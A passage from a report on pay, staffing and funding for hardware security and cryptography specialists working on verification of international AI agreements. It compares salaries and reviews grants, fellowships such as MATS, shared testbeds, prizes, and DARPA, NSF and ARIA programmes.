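| Amazon | Firmware and hardware security | $159,300–$202,400 | Sign-on payments and shares |
| AMD | Chip security architecture | $128,400–$192,600 | Not listed |
| RareSkills | Applied zero-knowledge proofs | $180,000–$280,000 | Equity |
| Succinct | Senior zero-knowledge proofs | $175,000–$225,000 | Not listed |

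The lowest salary Anthropic offers in these adverts, $320,000, is higher than the maximum at every chipmaker, cloud or blockchain company in the table except Nvidia. Experience explains part of the gap. Google, for example, asks for only two years in each of several skills for its chip reviewer. Nvidia and Anthropic are a fairer comparison, because Nvidia requires eight years and Anthropic prefers at least eight. Anthropic's $405,000 is still 14% above the maximum for Nvidia's higher grade.

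AI companies can justify these salaries by what a theft would cost them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on risks from AI and other technologies, points out in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models whose weights are simple files. If a model cost $500 million, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of losing its whole value is worth $500,000, and one good engineer could plausibly achieve that. A non-profit has no such asset to protect, so it can't offset the engineer's salary with avoided losses.

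### Visa filings and official wages

Advertised pay can be checked against visa records, because American employers must declare a wage when they sponsor a worker for an H-1B visa. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Computer Hardware Engineers Salary* lists 181 filings for hardware engineers in fiscal year 2026, with a median wage of $181,299. OpenAI's four filings average $402,500. The averages at Google, Microsoft and Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, are all close to $195,000, and Nvidia's three filings average $175,553. The filings cover all kinds of hardware engineers, and OpenAI's four are a small sample, but its average is again about twice that of the cloud companies.

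Nvidia pays much more for senior staff. Its filings list salaries of up to $368,000 for managers of hardware engineers and $488,750 for directors of chip architecture, according to NDTV, which notes that the figures exclude shares and bonuses. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at NVIDIA Corporation* gives a median of $196,000 across all occupations.

The filings also suggest which companies are hiring more from abroad. In the first half of fiscal 2026, Nvidia obtained certification for about 1,200 roles, up from around 1,000 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much the World’s Most Valuable Company Pays Staff*. Google's total fell from 5,100 to about 2,200, and Amazon's from 6,100 to 4,300. Most of these jobs are outside hardware security, and the $100,000 visa charge may have discouraged applications. Still, the cloud companies may not be competing as hard as Nvidia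 for foreign specialists.

Official wage statistics cover much broader groups than hardware security engineers and applied cryptographers. American hardware engineers earned a mean wage of $162,670 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Their median was $161,740, according to Wagedex's *Computer Hardware Engineer Salary*, which uses the same survey. Information security analysts, who mostly protect company networks, earned a median of $129,180, and only a tenth earned more than $199,850, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. Neither group is a good substitute for people who can secure a chip, and a grant-maker who budgets from these medians will underestimate what an experienced specialist costs.

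Pay for hardware engineers has been rising, but estimates of how fast differ widely. The salary-comparison company Levels.fyi found a 15% increase in 2025, and its co-founder Zuhayeer Musa attributed the renewed demand to AI infrastructure, according to IT Brew's *Hardware engineers got a pay bump in 2025* (2026). The official median rose by only about 4% between May 2024 and May 2025, but it comes from a survey that combines three years of responses and leaves out many bonuses, so it is slow to reflect sudden increases. Levels.fyi collects many of its figures from staff at large technology companies. Pay for specialists in AI hardware has probably risen faster than the official figures show, but 15% may be too high for the occupation as a whole.

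### Universities, governments and verification employers

Pay is lower in public service. In May 2024 the median hardware engineer in the federal government earned $134,430, compared with $162,460 at makers of chips and other electronic components, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Hardware Engineers*. The median in research and development was $179,190, but that category includes commercial laboratories. The main federal pay scale ends just under $200,000, though some agencies have special scales for technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised senior technical posts at about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but less than half of Anthropic's $405,000.

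Universities usually pay even less at the start of a career. An American postdoctoral researcher typically earns $60,000 to $80,000, so a new researcher who can extract keys from chips could more than double their salary by joining Amazon. Professors can often earn consulting income and have more freedom to choose problems, but there are few permanent posts.

The three employers known to be hiring people to build verification prototypes can't all compete for staff in the same way. RAND is a non-profit and cannot offer shares. Amodo hires in Britain, where hardware engineers earn considerably less than in California, so the same budget can hire more of them, but American AI companies also recruit in London. Lucid Computing is a start-up and can offer shares, though of uncertain value. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from a research training programme, describes the company's business as building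 computing clusters that can prove where and how they ran a piece of work. Some ordinary customers will pay for that, so Lucid can fund part of its verification work from sales.

### How shares keep people in place

Shares that a company grants to an employee usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages, often over four years. An employee who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Suppose an engineer received $200,000 of Nvidia shares in October 2022, to vest in four equal yearly parts. Three years later, the last part, worth $50,000 when granted, would not yet have vested. Nvidia's share price had risen more than tenfold by then, so an engineer who left would have given up shares worth over $500,000.

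Another technology company can grant new hires shares to replace the unvested ones they give up, but a university or a non-profit generally cannot. Unvested shares therefore discourage moves to verification work more than moves to a competitor. New grants each year prolong the effect, because some shares are always about to vest. The best time to approach a specialist is after a large grant has vested, or when staff of a private company have just had a chance to sell their shares. Someone who has already made a lot of money can afford to take a much lower salary.

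Tokens work in a similar way but tend to be riskier. Succinct, for instance, launched its PROVE token in August 2025. A company can promise an employee tokens before anyone can trade them, and their price may collapse before the employee is allowed to sell, leaving the employee with much less reason to stay. Base salaries at blockchain companies are close to Nvidia's and well below those at AI companies, so a cryptographer who doesn't expect the token to do well now has a financial reason to move to AI.

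### Bidding for people who already exist

Higher pay can't quickly increase the number of specialists, because they take five to nine years to train. Suppose only six people can lead the design of a high-security enclosure, and five employers want two each. Four of the ten posts will stay empty however much the employers pay. Salaries only determine which employers have the vacancies, and a non-profit would probably be one of them.

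Even the broader occupation of hardware engineering is growing slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US hardware engineers will rise from 76,800 in 2024 to 82,400 in 2034, or about 560 a year. It expects 4,700 openings a year, so nearly nine in ten would replace people who retire or change occupation. Employers therefore recruit mostly from one another.

Some specialists accept less money for work they consider important, but OpenAI and Anthropic also appeal to a sense of purpose, which limits how much this helps verification employers. Both companies begin their job adverts with a mission to make AI benefit humanity, and an engineer can sincerely believe that protecting a model from theft contributes to it. To recruit that engineer, a verification project has to explain why its work would do more good.

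Many other employers also offer interesting problems. The blockchain company in the RareSkills advert promises hard problems at the forefront of the field and code that institutions will depend on. Verification work can set engineers against an unusually strong opponent, a state that owns the machine and knows its design. Someone who enjoys breaking security may find that more attractive than working on another phone or payment card.

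Freedom to publish is probably the strongest advantage verification projects have in recruiting. Rival governments would need to inspect the design of a treaty device, so its builders could discuss most of their work openly, whereas a company usually keeps its servers' weaknesses confidential. But publishing also makes researchers more employable elsewhere. Anthropic prefers applicants for its offensive security post to have given at least five talks as first author at leading security conferences. A young researcher who builds that record on a verification project might then qualify for a job at twice the salary.

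How a recruit's pay would change depends on where they work now. Moving from $405,000 at Anthropic to $180,000 would cut their salary by 56%, before counting shares. The middle of AMD's advertised range is $160,500, so someone there might get a small raise in salary, though they could lose shares. Projects with limited money will have a better chance of recruiting from chipmakers, testing laboratories and universities than from AI companies.

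### What ten engineers cost for three years

Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in total through its call for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which closed in June 2025. A single project with ten engineers for three years would use 30 person-years. If payroll taxes, benefits and office costs add 30% to salaries, the cost is

10 × 3 × salary × 1.3.

The table uses the federal median to represent pay at a low-paying non-profit and the research and development median for a higher-paying one. For industry, it uses the midpoints of Nvidia's lower pay grade for root-of-trust architects and OpenAI's pay range for its hardware architect.

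| Pay level | Salary per engineer | Total for ten engineers | Person-years that $2 million buys | Person-years that $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low non-profit | $134,430 | $5.2 million | 11 | 57 |
| Generous non-profit | $179,190 | $7.0 million | 9 | 43 |
| Nvidia | $235,750 | $9.2 million | 7 | 33 |
| OpenAI | $391,500 | $15.3 million | 4 | 20 |

The industry totals leave out shares, so the real difference is larger. The low end of Longview's range, $2 million, would employ ten people for a little over a year at low non-profit pay, or for less than five months at OpenAI's. The high end, $10 million, would cover the team at every pay level except OpenAI's, but only if one project received all the funding in the call. Longview also wanted to fund prototypes, red teams and workshops.

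Equipment makes the budget tighter. A rack-scale AI system costs over $3 million, which would bring the total cost to $8.2 million for a team on low non-profit pay and $12.2 million for one on Nvidia's pay. A team could rent or borrow hardware instead, but few owners will lend a server for tests that involve drilling into it.

Hiring the cheapest team might waste money, because someone who has never seen an expert defeat a sealed device could spend a year on an enclosure with an obvious weakness. A mixed team may be better. Two leaders on $400,000 and eight engineers on $180,000 would cost $8.7 million over three years, still within $10 million. The eight engineers might resent the difference in pay, and many non-profits have pay scales that rule it out, but a project with two people who know how such devices fail is more likely to produce something worth testing.

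### Blockchain as a rival and a source of people

Blockchain companies have been the main commercial employers of people who design zero-knowledge proofs. They use the proofs to confirm large batches of transactions without making every computer on the network repeat them. The *Core Zero-Knowledge (ZK) Engineer* at Consensys, for example, builds circuits and provers for such a system on Ethereum. An engineer who takes that job isn't available to speed up proofs for neural networks.

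But without blockchain there would be far fewer such engineers to recruit. Proof systems were mostly a subject for theorists until Zcash and later Ethereum projects needed them to work quickly and reliably. Those projects paid for open-source libraries. Kang's ZKML compiler, for example, builds on halo2, a library from the company behind Zcash. Baby Bear, the number field from the earlier example, became popular through blockchain provers. AI verification projects can now use these tools for free and recruit from a group of people who have spent years finding out how proofs fail.

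Hiring at blockchain companies follows cryptocurrency prices and investor sentiment. Polygon Labs, which had invested heavily in zero-knowledge technology, cut about 60 people, 19% of its staff, in February 2024. Matter Labs, which develops the proof-based network ZKsync, cut 16% that September. In October 2024 Consensys cut 20%, or more than 160 people, and partly blamed the cost of legal disputes with American regulators. Still, the company in the RareSkills advert was hiring in 2025, and Succinct was advertising its senior post in March 2026.

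Polygon and Consensys together laid off about 220 people. If one in twenty worked on proofs, that would be 11 people, not far below the roughly 15 engineers Milton counted working full time on AI verification in 2026. The real number may have been lower, because companies often lay off sales and support staff first. Even so, a verification employer with money and open posts in late 2024 could have noticeably grown the field. Longview's call didn't close until June 2025, when the good candidates had probably found other jobs. A funder who wants to benefit from the next downturn needs to be able to make an offer within weeks.

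AI companies may now compete more strongly for cryptographers than blockchain companies do. OpenAI advertised a job as *Hardware Security Engineer, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* at $308,000 to $465,000 plus equity, so even the minimum was above the maximum in both blockchain adverts. The job mixes cryptography with hardware and wouldn't suit every designer of proof systems, but Anthropic's FlashProve shows that AI developers also want people who work on proofs themselves.

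### Demand from post-quantum cryptography

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography used to protect most of the internet and sign most firmware. NIST published its first three replacement standards in August 2024. The US National Security Agency expects new equipment for national security systems to support quantum-resistant methods from January 2027, so suppliers have had to start work well before a quantum computer that powerful exists.

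Chips need attention early because a later software update may not be able to fix secure boot if its permanent part can check only an old kind of signature. The new cryptographic methods can also leak keys through side channels, and finding those leaks takes the same laboratory skills as attacking a verification device.

Chipmakers and cloud companies are hiring for post-quantum cryptography. AMD advertised for a *Sr. Software Development Engineer* to test post-quantum implementations for side channels. Microsoft's *Principal Platform Security Architect* post combines chip security with post-quantum cryptography. NVIDIA's *Senior Systems Software Security Engineer* post, advertised in July 2026 at $152,000 to $287,500 across two grades, lists a thorough understanding of the post-quantum transition as an advantage. We can't tell from these adverts how many people do this work, and in NVIDIA's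 case the skill is only one of several. Demand for post-quantum skills is real, but there is no good evidence that it draws more specialists away from verification than AI companies do.

Some of the work on the transition to quantum-resistant cryptography is also useful for verification. An attestation report is worthless if a state can forge the signature on it, so a device meant to last ten years needs quantum-resistant keys. OpenTitan already supports a quantum-resistant signature for secure boot, and a FlexHEG team could build on that. Many engineers will have experience with side channels by the time the transition ends, but it may not end until the mid-2030s.

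### How far commercial work helps verification

Engineers who join a chipmaker or an AI company arguably still contribute to verification, because the company pays for their training and its products often do part of what a Verifier needs. For example, Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Platform Integration* role involves building software that uses attestation evidence, device identities and information about how machines connect to each other. A treaty Verifier would want similar software to check that a declared cluster has the right number of chips in the right arrangement. Anthropic has a commercial reason to build its software now, even without a treaty.

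Large buyers can also change what chipmakers sell. OpenAI wants its hardware architect to work with vendors and chip manufacturers on designs that meet its security requirements. An independent research group that asks Nvidia for better memory protection may have little influence, but a customer that buys hundreds of thousands of chips can make it a condition of the order. Everyone else who buys that chip may also benefit.

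The argument is strongest for zero-knowledge proofs. Like a foreign Verifier, a customer who doesn't trust an AI company to run the promised model wants a proof that the company can't forge. Faster commercial provers can therefore be reused almost directly. The main differences are that a state can spend more on finding an error and that an agreement may require proofs of training, which few ordinary customers need.

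The argument is weaker for physical security, because companies trust their own management but a treaty Verifier can't trust it. Anthropic may employ excellent people to attack its servers, but their job is to make those servers safe for Anthropic. If Anthropic had to prove its compliance to a foreign government, these people would be working for the Prover, so they could not act as independent inspectors. Confidentiality agreements might also prevent them from telling an inspector about weaknesses they had found.

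Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals is a good indication of the work the market had not done by 2025. Longview asked for enclosures that fit existing Nvidia hardware, independent attacks on the security features of leading AI chips, sensors that infer a chip's work from its power use, and licences that a chip needs to keep running at full speed. A company gains little from a sensor that lets outsiders monitor it, and a chipmaker has no obvious reason to fund outside researchers to find flaws that it can't repair in chips already sold.

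Companies have begun to fill one gap on the list, checking where a chip is. The usual method is to time a message from a server at a known location to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for its customers, and Lucid is developing certificates that prove which country a chip is in. Export controls have created a market for this because companies want to show that their chips haven't reached a forbidden destination.

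Physical attacks by a machine's owner remain largely outside that market. Lucid proposes a research project for MATS fellows on what someone with physical access to a machine can achieve against its security. Lucid's ordinary customers may never need the answer, because they can choose a data centre whose owner they trust.

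## Fellowships, grants and incubators for AI verification

Ordinary customers rarely pay for protection against a machine's own owner, so work on it depends on donors and governments. Donors run most of the existing programmes. Some programmes pay newcomers to learn, some pay experienced specialists to change field, and others only introduce people to funders and employers. Very few have published what the people they supported went on to do.

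### Grants to teams

The best public record of funding for AI verification is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), which lists $4.1 million in recommended grants for FlexHEG research. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute.

| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects, on security layers and standards) | $1,342,000 |
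| Amodo | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

Three companies, Earendil, Amodo and TamperSec, account for about three-quarters of the $4.1 million total (roughly £3.2 million at the time). If Milton is right that all spending on technical verification for international agreements comes to between £5 million and £15 million, this round could be from a fifth to nearly two-thirds of it. A few of the grants may have fallen through, since the fund warned that some might be too difficult to finalise.

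The grants were for general support, so the recipients could hire whomever they needed. Amodo's share would pay for about six years of one engineer's work at £150,000 a year. By 2026 the company was building its pilot and looking for more engineers, but it is unclear how much of that the grant paid for. The universities' grants would add most to the pool of specialists if they went to doctoral students, who might stay in hardware security for decades, but the fund's list doesn't show whether they did.

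Longview Philanthropy followed in 2025 with its call for $2 million to $10 million of research on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Engineers who had never written a grant proposal could easily apply. They could start by sending 300 words about themselves and their idea, which Longview expected to take less than an hour, and Longview would help promising applicants develop a plan or find collaborators. Individuals, companies and universities from any country could apply. But Longview aimed to answer the first message within a month and decide within three months of a full application, and by then an engineer laid off by a blockchain company would probably have found another job.

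The most ambitious item in the call was a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit with full-time staff and one technical goal, in this case building FlexHEG devices. Longview considered giving it an initial $2 million to $10 million and hoped for working devices in two to three years. It wanted founders from industry who had already developed complex, security-critical hardware. At generous non-profit pay, $10 million would fund about 43 person-years, just above the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 42 to 92, with nothing left for equipment. The grant could have paid for a first prototype, but the founders would have had to start raising more money almost immediately.

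Outsiders cannot easily find out what the call funded. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, a period that includes the call's deadline, but Longview offers its report on those grants only to people who might donate over $100,000. In a review of 2025, Longview wrote that it had directed more than $50 million and "helped catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms, but it named no recipients in that field. Its logo also appears in the publicity for the AViD workshop. IFP wrote in August 2026 that no organisation had a mandate to make sure verification technology would be ready when needed, so if Longview did fund a FlexHEG organisation, that group had not yet taken on this role.

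### Paying experienced people to change field

Unlike most of these grants, Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* is for experienced people who don't yet know what they want to build. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays them for six months to two years to study a problem and plan a project. It covers research costs and tries to match their current salary, up to a cap that it calls generous but does not state. People can apply alone or in teams of up to three.

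The first group works on securing advanced AI. Coefficient Giving wants people who have done security work for governments, cloud companies, hardware makers or AI developers, or who are exceptional in an area such as AI hardware or firmware. Verifying that large computing workloads comply with the law or an international agreement is only one of the six problems it lists. Another is protecting model weights from theft, which will be much more familiar to a security engineer from industry. The first group could therefore succeed without adding anyone to the verification field.

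Matching salaries removes one of the main reasons for a specialist to stay at a chipmaker, but it doesn't replace unvested shares, which may be worth more than the salary for a long-serving Nvidia engineer. The incubator also doesn't sponsor visas. Someone in India or Taiwan can take part from home and travel for short periods, but can't use the programme to move to an American laboratory.

Ideally, a participant finishes by asking Coefficient Giving for a grant of $10 million or more and hiring a team. Others might start a company, create a team inside an existing organisation or find a better job. The incubator doesn't guarantee project funding. Even one participant could have a large effect, because a founder with $10 million can create ten new posts, but the founder would still have to find engineers to fill them. Applications for the first group closed in June 2026, and Coefficient Giving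 expects most people to need about a year, so there are no results yet. A participant who takes the full two years won't finish until 2028.

### Three months at MATS

MATS is the main fellowship for people new to the field. It places fellows with mentors for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. For the group starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. It also covers a J-1 exchange visa for fellows who need one, but they will need a different visa to take a permanent job in the United States afterward.

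One of MATS's seven tracks is systems security. MATS says that strong candidates for it have come from chip design, cryptography, embedded systems, government security work and hacking competitions, and that they don't need experience in machine learning. A chip designer who joins as a newcomer to AI verification may therefore already have ten years' experience in the hard part of the work.

Kristian Rönn and Greg Kollmer, two of Lucid Computing's founders, mentor the stream that MATS runs with the company. Fellows can work on showing which model ran on which hardware, attacking confidential computing, proving where a chip is, or studying which export controls a regulator could enforce with such tools. Another MATS mentor, Gabriel Kulp, used to work on hardware-enabled mechanisms at RAND and now runs Intelligence Security Laboratories, a non-profit that develops security for the most sensitive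 AI data centres. According to MATS's page *Gabriel Kulp*, his fellows can use a GPU fitted with sensors and read the measurements in the same software notebook that runs the AI model. This lets someone who has never wired up a sensor collect real measurements.

These programmes have produced some visible results. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, Naci Cankaya took part in MATS and now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Cankaya co-designed the network tap at the edge of the data centre and later appealed for more specialists. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham both list MATS as an affiliation, and Kimpson also works in the mathematics department of the University of Melbourne.

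MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but this covers every subject MATS teaches, and there is no separate figure for verification or hardware. The 75% would include a fellow who left to protect Anthropic's servers. The figure also doesn't measure MATS's effect, because many applicants had already decided to work on AI safety. A fairer test would compare applicants MATS narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, by counting how many in each group were building verification hardware a few years later.

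### Can a short fellowship produce a hardware designer?

Twelve weeks is too short to teach someone to design secure hardware. A fellow who finished a chip design on the first day would probably not receive the manufactured chip before the fellowship ended, because even small designs on shared production runs take months. Fellows who show promise can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS says it accepted about 80% of recent extension applicants. An extended fellowship lasts at most about 15 months in total, while learning secure firmware takes three to five years and becoming a hardware security specialist takes five to nine.

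Fellows produce work that they can finish in the time available. MATS lists security audits, technical specifications, prototype defences, demonstrations of attacks and proposals for verification protocols. In three months, a good firmware engineer could find a flaw in an attestation system, and a mathematician could work out what a power meter can reveal. Neither would be ready to lead the design of an enclosure that a foreign state will try to open, because that requires having seen several designs fail.

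A fellowship is much better at showing people who already have a skill how to use it. An engineer from a payment-card laboratory knows how to attack a chip but has always assumed that the customer was honest. A few weeks with someone who understands treaty verification could correct that assumption and make the engineer's years of training useful to the field. The number of such people who apply limits this route. They may not want to leave a permanent job for three months at $6,400 a month, which is less than half of what a typical American hardware engineer earns. Taking unpaid leave or doing the fellowship part-time would be a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the employer might benefit from what they learned.

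### One postdoc on proofs of training compute

A small grant can achieve a lot when the recipient already has colleagues and a laboratory. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes one such case in unusual detail. Manifund is a website where people publish proposals and donors choose which to fund. The applicant wanted to design ways for AI developers to prove facts about a training run, starting with an upper limit on the number of operations used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage.

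The budget came to about $8,000 a month:

| Item | Per month | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $6,000 | $72,000 |
| Expenses | $1,500 | $18,000 |
| Overhead | $500 | $6,000 |
| Total | $8,000 | $96,000 |

The applicant asked for four to twelve months of funding, or about $32,000 to $96,000. The lower amount would be enough to start on a protocol, but hardly enough to design one, look for attacks and write up the result.

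The money would go further than its size suggests because of the people the postdoc would work with. The postdoc would join the cryptographer Ky Nguyen's team at LIP6, a computer science laboratory at Sorbonne University in Paris. The applicant had already written a paper with Nguyen and Pierre Peigné on verifying training, and expected to learn from Nguyen and another experienced cryptographer, Dimitris Kolonelos. Other people would build prototypes, run experiments and make the code faster. That would leave the postdoc free to do work that doesn't require an AI server: designing protocols, trying to break them and writing them in Lean and Rocq, programs that check mathematical proofs.

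The applicant acknowledged that the project might fail to find a protocol that was both secure and affordable. In that case, the team would publish an analysis of how cost rises with security, and perhaps prove that some combinations of security and cost are impossible. This would also be useful, because funders could stop paying people to look for them.

An outside adviser, Gavin Leech, recommended the grant, and Manifund approved it. In October 2026, Manifund obtained an experimental rating from the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, which described the budget as modest and transparent but listed two concerns. Proofs for the largest training runs might never be efficient enough, and the proposal had little on the applicant's track record or on milestones. Both concerns are reasonable, though the second matters less when the applicant's team includes experienced cryptographers.

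The applicant had also received about $60,000 earlier from Coefficient Giving, through a programme for people changing career, though not for this project. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept will take about 36 months, so even the full twelve months would cover only a third of that. To finish the work, the postdoc would need two more grants or a job. Each application takes time from research, and a cryptographer with good results will receive other offers in the meantime.

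The result is not yet known, but a funder could pay for ten such postdocs for a year for less than $1 million, if ten suitable laboratories each have a senior cryptographer with time to supervise. The same grant per person would not be enough for someone learning to attack chips, because a laser station alone can cost more than that.

### Hackathons and small research grants

After the AViD workshop in May 2026, the organisers offered research grants with quick decisions and took applications until 8 June. *AViD Workshop 2026* also advertised a week-long summer hackathon in Cambridge, England, where researchers and engineers could study AI verification, then present ideas to funders and employers. The grants and the hackathon could be useful for someone who first heard about the subject at the workshop, because they offered a next step within weeks. There is no public record of who received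 the grants or how many people found work through the hackathon.

Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons, held a similar event with a track on hardware verification. Prizes totaled only $2,000 across five tracks, and each team received $400 of computing credit, according to Meetup. The more valuable reward was a faster route to an interview at Lucid Computing, which was hiring engineers in San Francisco for hardware security, network security and low-level software. A few days is too short to train a hardware security engineer, but it lets an employer learn a lot about how a candidate works. Lucid could easily publish how many people it hired this way, which would help other employers decide whether to copy the idea.

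IFP also invited proposals on AI verification and evaluation. It offered to publish the best ones, pay each author $10,000, and help find funding and people to carry them out. This suits specialists who see how to solve a problem but can't leave their jobs to do it.

Academic researchers seem keen to apply when money is available. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, announced two grants of $45,500 each, chosen from 35 proposals from 32 organisations. One went to David Oswald and Qifan Wang of Durham University, who study how information leaks from protected GPUs that run language models. Some of the 33 rejected proposals were probably weak or had little to do with AI, but funding all 35 at the same rate would have cost only about $1.6 million. A verification funder could ask the consortium to forward its own call to the unsuccessful applicants, who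 already have the skills and a research question. Grants of this size would not pay for a full year of a typical American postdoc, so they are better for adding a verification project to an existing laboratory than for creating a new post.

### What a recruit needs besides a stipend

Fellows need jobs when they finish, and only three employers are known to be hiring people to build prototypes. If MATS trained 20 people a year for this work and those employers had room for five, most of the others would have to live on short grants or leave for industry. A funder who pays for fellowships but not jobs is partly training staff for AI companies. This is one reason grants to teams may enlarge the field more than the same amount spent on stipends.

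Recruits also need senior people to check their work, and the field has few of them. If each of the 15 full-time engineers Milton counted spent one day a week supervising a newcomer, the field would lose a fifth of its capacity, the equivalent of three full-time engineers. The newcomers might make up for the lost time within a year, but managers with a deadline will be tempted not to take any. Retired engineers from chipmakers and testing laboratories could supervise instead. They have the experience and no longer depend on unvested shares, though they may still owe their former employers confidentiality.

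The third need is equipment, which stipends do almost nothing to provide. A MATS fellow's computing budget is at most $48,000 over three months, so buying one rack-scale system at IFP's price of more than $3 million would take the budgets of over 60 fellows. Renting chips by the hour is cheaper and works well for much research, such as comparing two methods of re-running a model. But a cloud company won't let a customer cut open the server, attach probes to its memory or test whether a mesh still works after six months of heat and vibration.

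Some teams can work without the most expensive machine. The attacks on memory encryption described earlier used equipment costing less than a laptop, on servers that a university can afford. A mechanical engineer can test an enclosure around a heater that gives off as much heat as a real chip. A team needs the rack when it has to show that its tap keeps up with real traffic or that its enclosure does not overheat a working system, and AI companies are queuing to buy the same machines.

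### Shared test equipment and prizes

IFP wants CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to lead a consortium with industry that would make grants, plan the technology and set up shared testbeds. AI and cloud companies would donate much of the hardware. Engineers from companies, government and non-profits would have direct access to it, with permission to tamper with components and even break them.

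This seems the most useful of IFP's proposals for people already in the field. Milton counted fewer than a dozen projects worldwide, so one or two good testbeds could serve nearly all of them, and a $3 million rack costs about as much as 13 person-years at generous non-profit pay. However, an ideal cluster would cost tens of millions of dollars, and donated equipment may come with conditions. For example, a chipmaker might want to approve any publication about weaknesses in its products. Before accepting the hardware, researchers should insist on the right to publish, because a rival government will not trust a security test if the manufacturer could suppress the results.

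The consortium would also run prizes. The simpler kind pays whoever solves a well-defined problem. IFP's examples are using measurements to identify what kind of job a data centre is running, and speeding up cryptographic proofs. Funders pay only for success, and an unknown student can beat a famous laboratory. But these prizes provide no hardware or money in advance, so they favour people who have another income and need only a computer, and they are a poor way to develop an enclosure. Companies now have commercial reasons to speed up proofs of a model's outputs, so IFP's second prize would be better aimed at proofs of training, which companies still have little commercial reason to develop.

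IFP's larger competition, an adversarial grand challenge, would give each chosen team a small computing cluster and a development budget. Teams might come from AI companies or national AI institutes. They would agree on mock treaties, install verification equipment and run real AI workloads. A team could win money by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated.

The competition would let dozens of engineers legally practise deceiving an inspector while controlling the whole building, which very few outside intelligence agencies have tried. Unlike former spies, they could also publish what they learned. The main difficulty is the expense. IFP has in mind clusters of less than one megawatt. Three racks would use well over a third of a megawatt and cost more than $9 million, so four teams with three racks each would need over $36 million of hardware before anyone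 was paid. Without large donations from industry, the organisers would have to begin with single servers, which would still be enough to practise many of the attacks.

IFP also wants the consortium to build a pilot data centre in which every part is verifiable, and to have intelligence agencies try to defeat it. The pilot would show whether taps, sensors and secure chips work together at a tolerable cost. It would need most of the field's engineers at once, so it makes sense only after some of the separate prototypes work. IFP accepts that the pilot would probably take several attempts.

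### Programmes at DARPA, the NSF and ARIA

Two American agencies could fund the work on a larger scale. IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for complete prototypes, as its predecessor did when it developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science, partly through X-Labs, a scheme for problems that ordinary university and company laboratories can't easily solve. Either agency could also support start-ups through small-business grants once the technology had a market.

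DARPA and the NSF already have a joint AI programme, AI Forge, which links universities with AI companies and intelligence agencies, in cooperation with CAISI (NSF, 2026). According to Griffin (2026), a guide for applicants, its three themes are understanding what happens inside AI models, keeping them under control and making them resist attack. Adding a fourth theme on verifying how chips are used might be quicker than starting a new programme, because the agencies and the non-profit that runs the forum already work together.

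But AI Forge would have to change its terms to suit hardware. Griffin expects grants of about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. The largest grant would not quite buy a rack, and many teams need more than a year to design, manufacture and test a chip. Short grants also give a professor little reason to take on a doctoral student who needs five years of support. A long NSF programme could pay for those students, which none of the philanthropic schemes described here are designed to do. The first of them would probably graduate after 2031, so the programme would be an investment in what the field might become in the next decade.

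Britain's ARIA is offering £20 million to develop security-critical software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. It plans to fund three to six teams at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, so one team's grant would be about as large as the whole 2024 FlexHEG round. Other specialists will attack the results. The call is about cyber defence in general, but a verification device needs this kind of software for secure boot and attestation. People who learn formal verification on an ARIA project could later apply it to a guarantee processor, and the attackers would gain experience too.

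### Bringing specialists into government in a crisis

A government may need specialists before these programmes have had time to work, for instance if two countries suddenly agree to limit AI training and have to send inspectors. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by LawAI, an AI law think tank, examines how the United States could call in outside experts within days or weeks. It focuses on emergencies such as stolen models and AI-assisted attacks rather than treaties, but hardware engineers are among the eight groups of experts it covers, and the same hiring rules would apply to them.

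The rules for bringing outside experts into government agencies are slow and awkward. One law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits and share the cost of their salaries, but it doesn't cover for-profit companies, which employ most of the people who can secure a chip. Agencies can appoint consultants from industry, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. A third route avoids that restriction but has no way to share salary costs. All three routinely take three to six months, and a security clearance for the most sensitive information can take more than a year.

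Stock ownership is also a problem, because an Nvidia engineer who owns Nvidia stock has a financial interest in whether Nvidia's chips pass inspection. The engineer could sell the stock, but few people would do that for a few weeks of government service.

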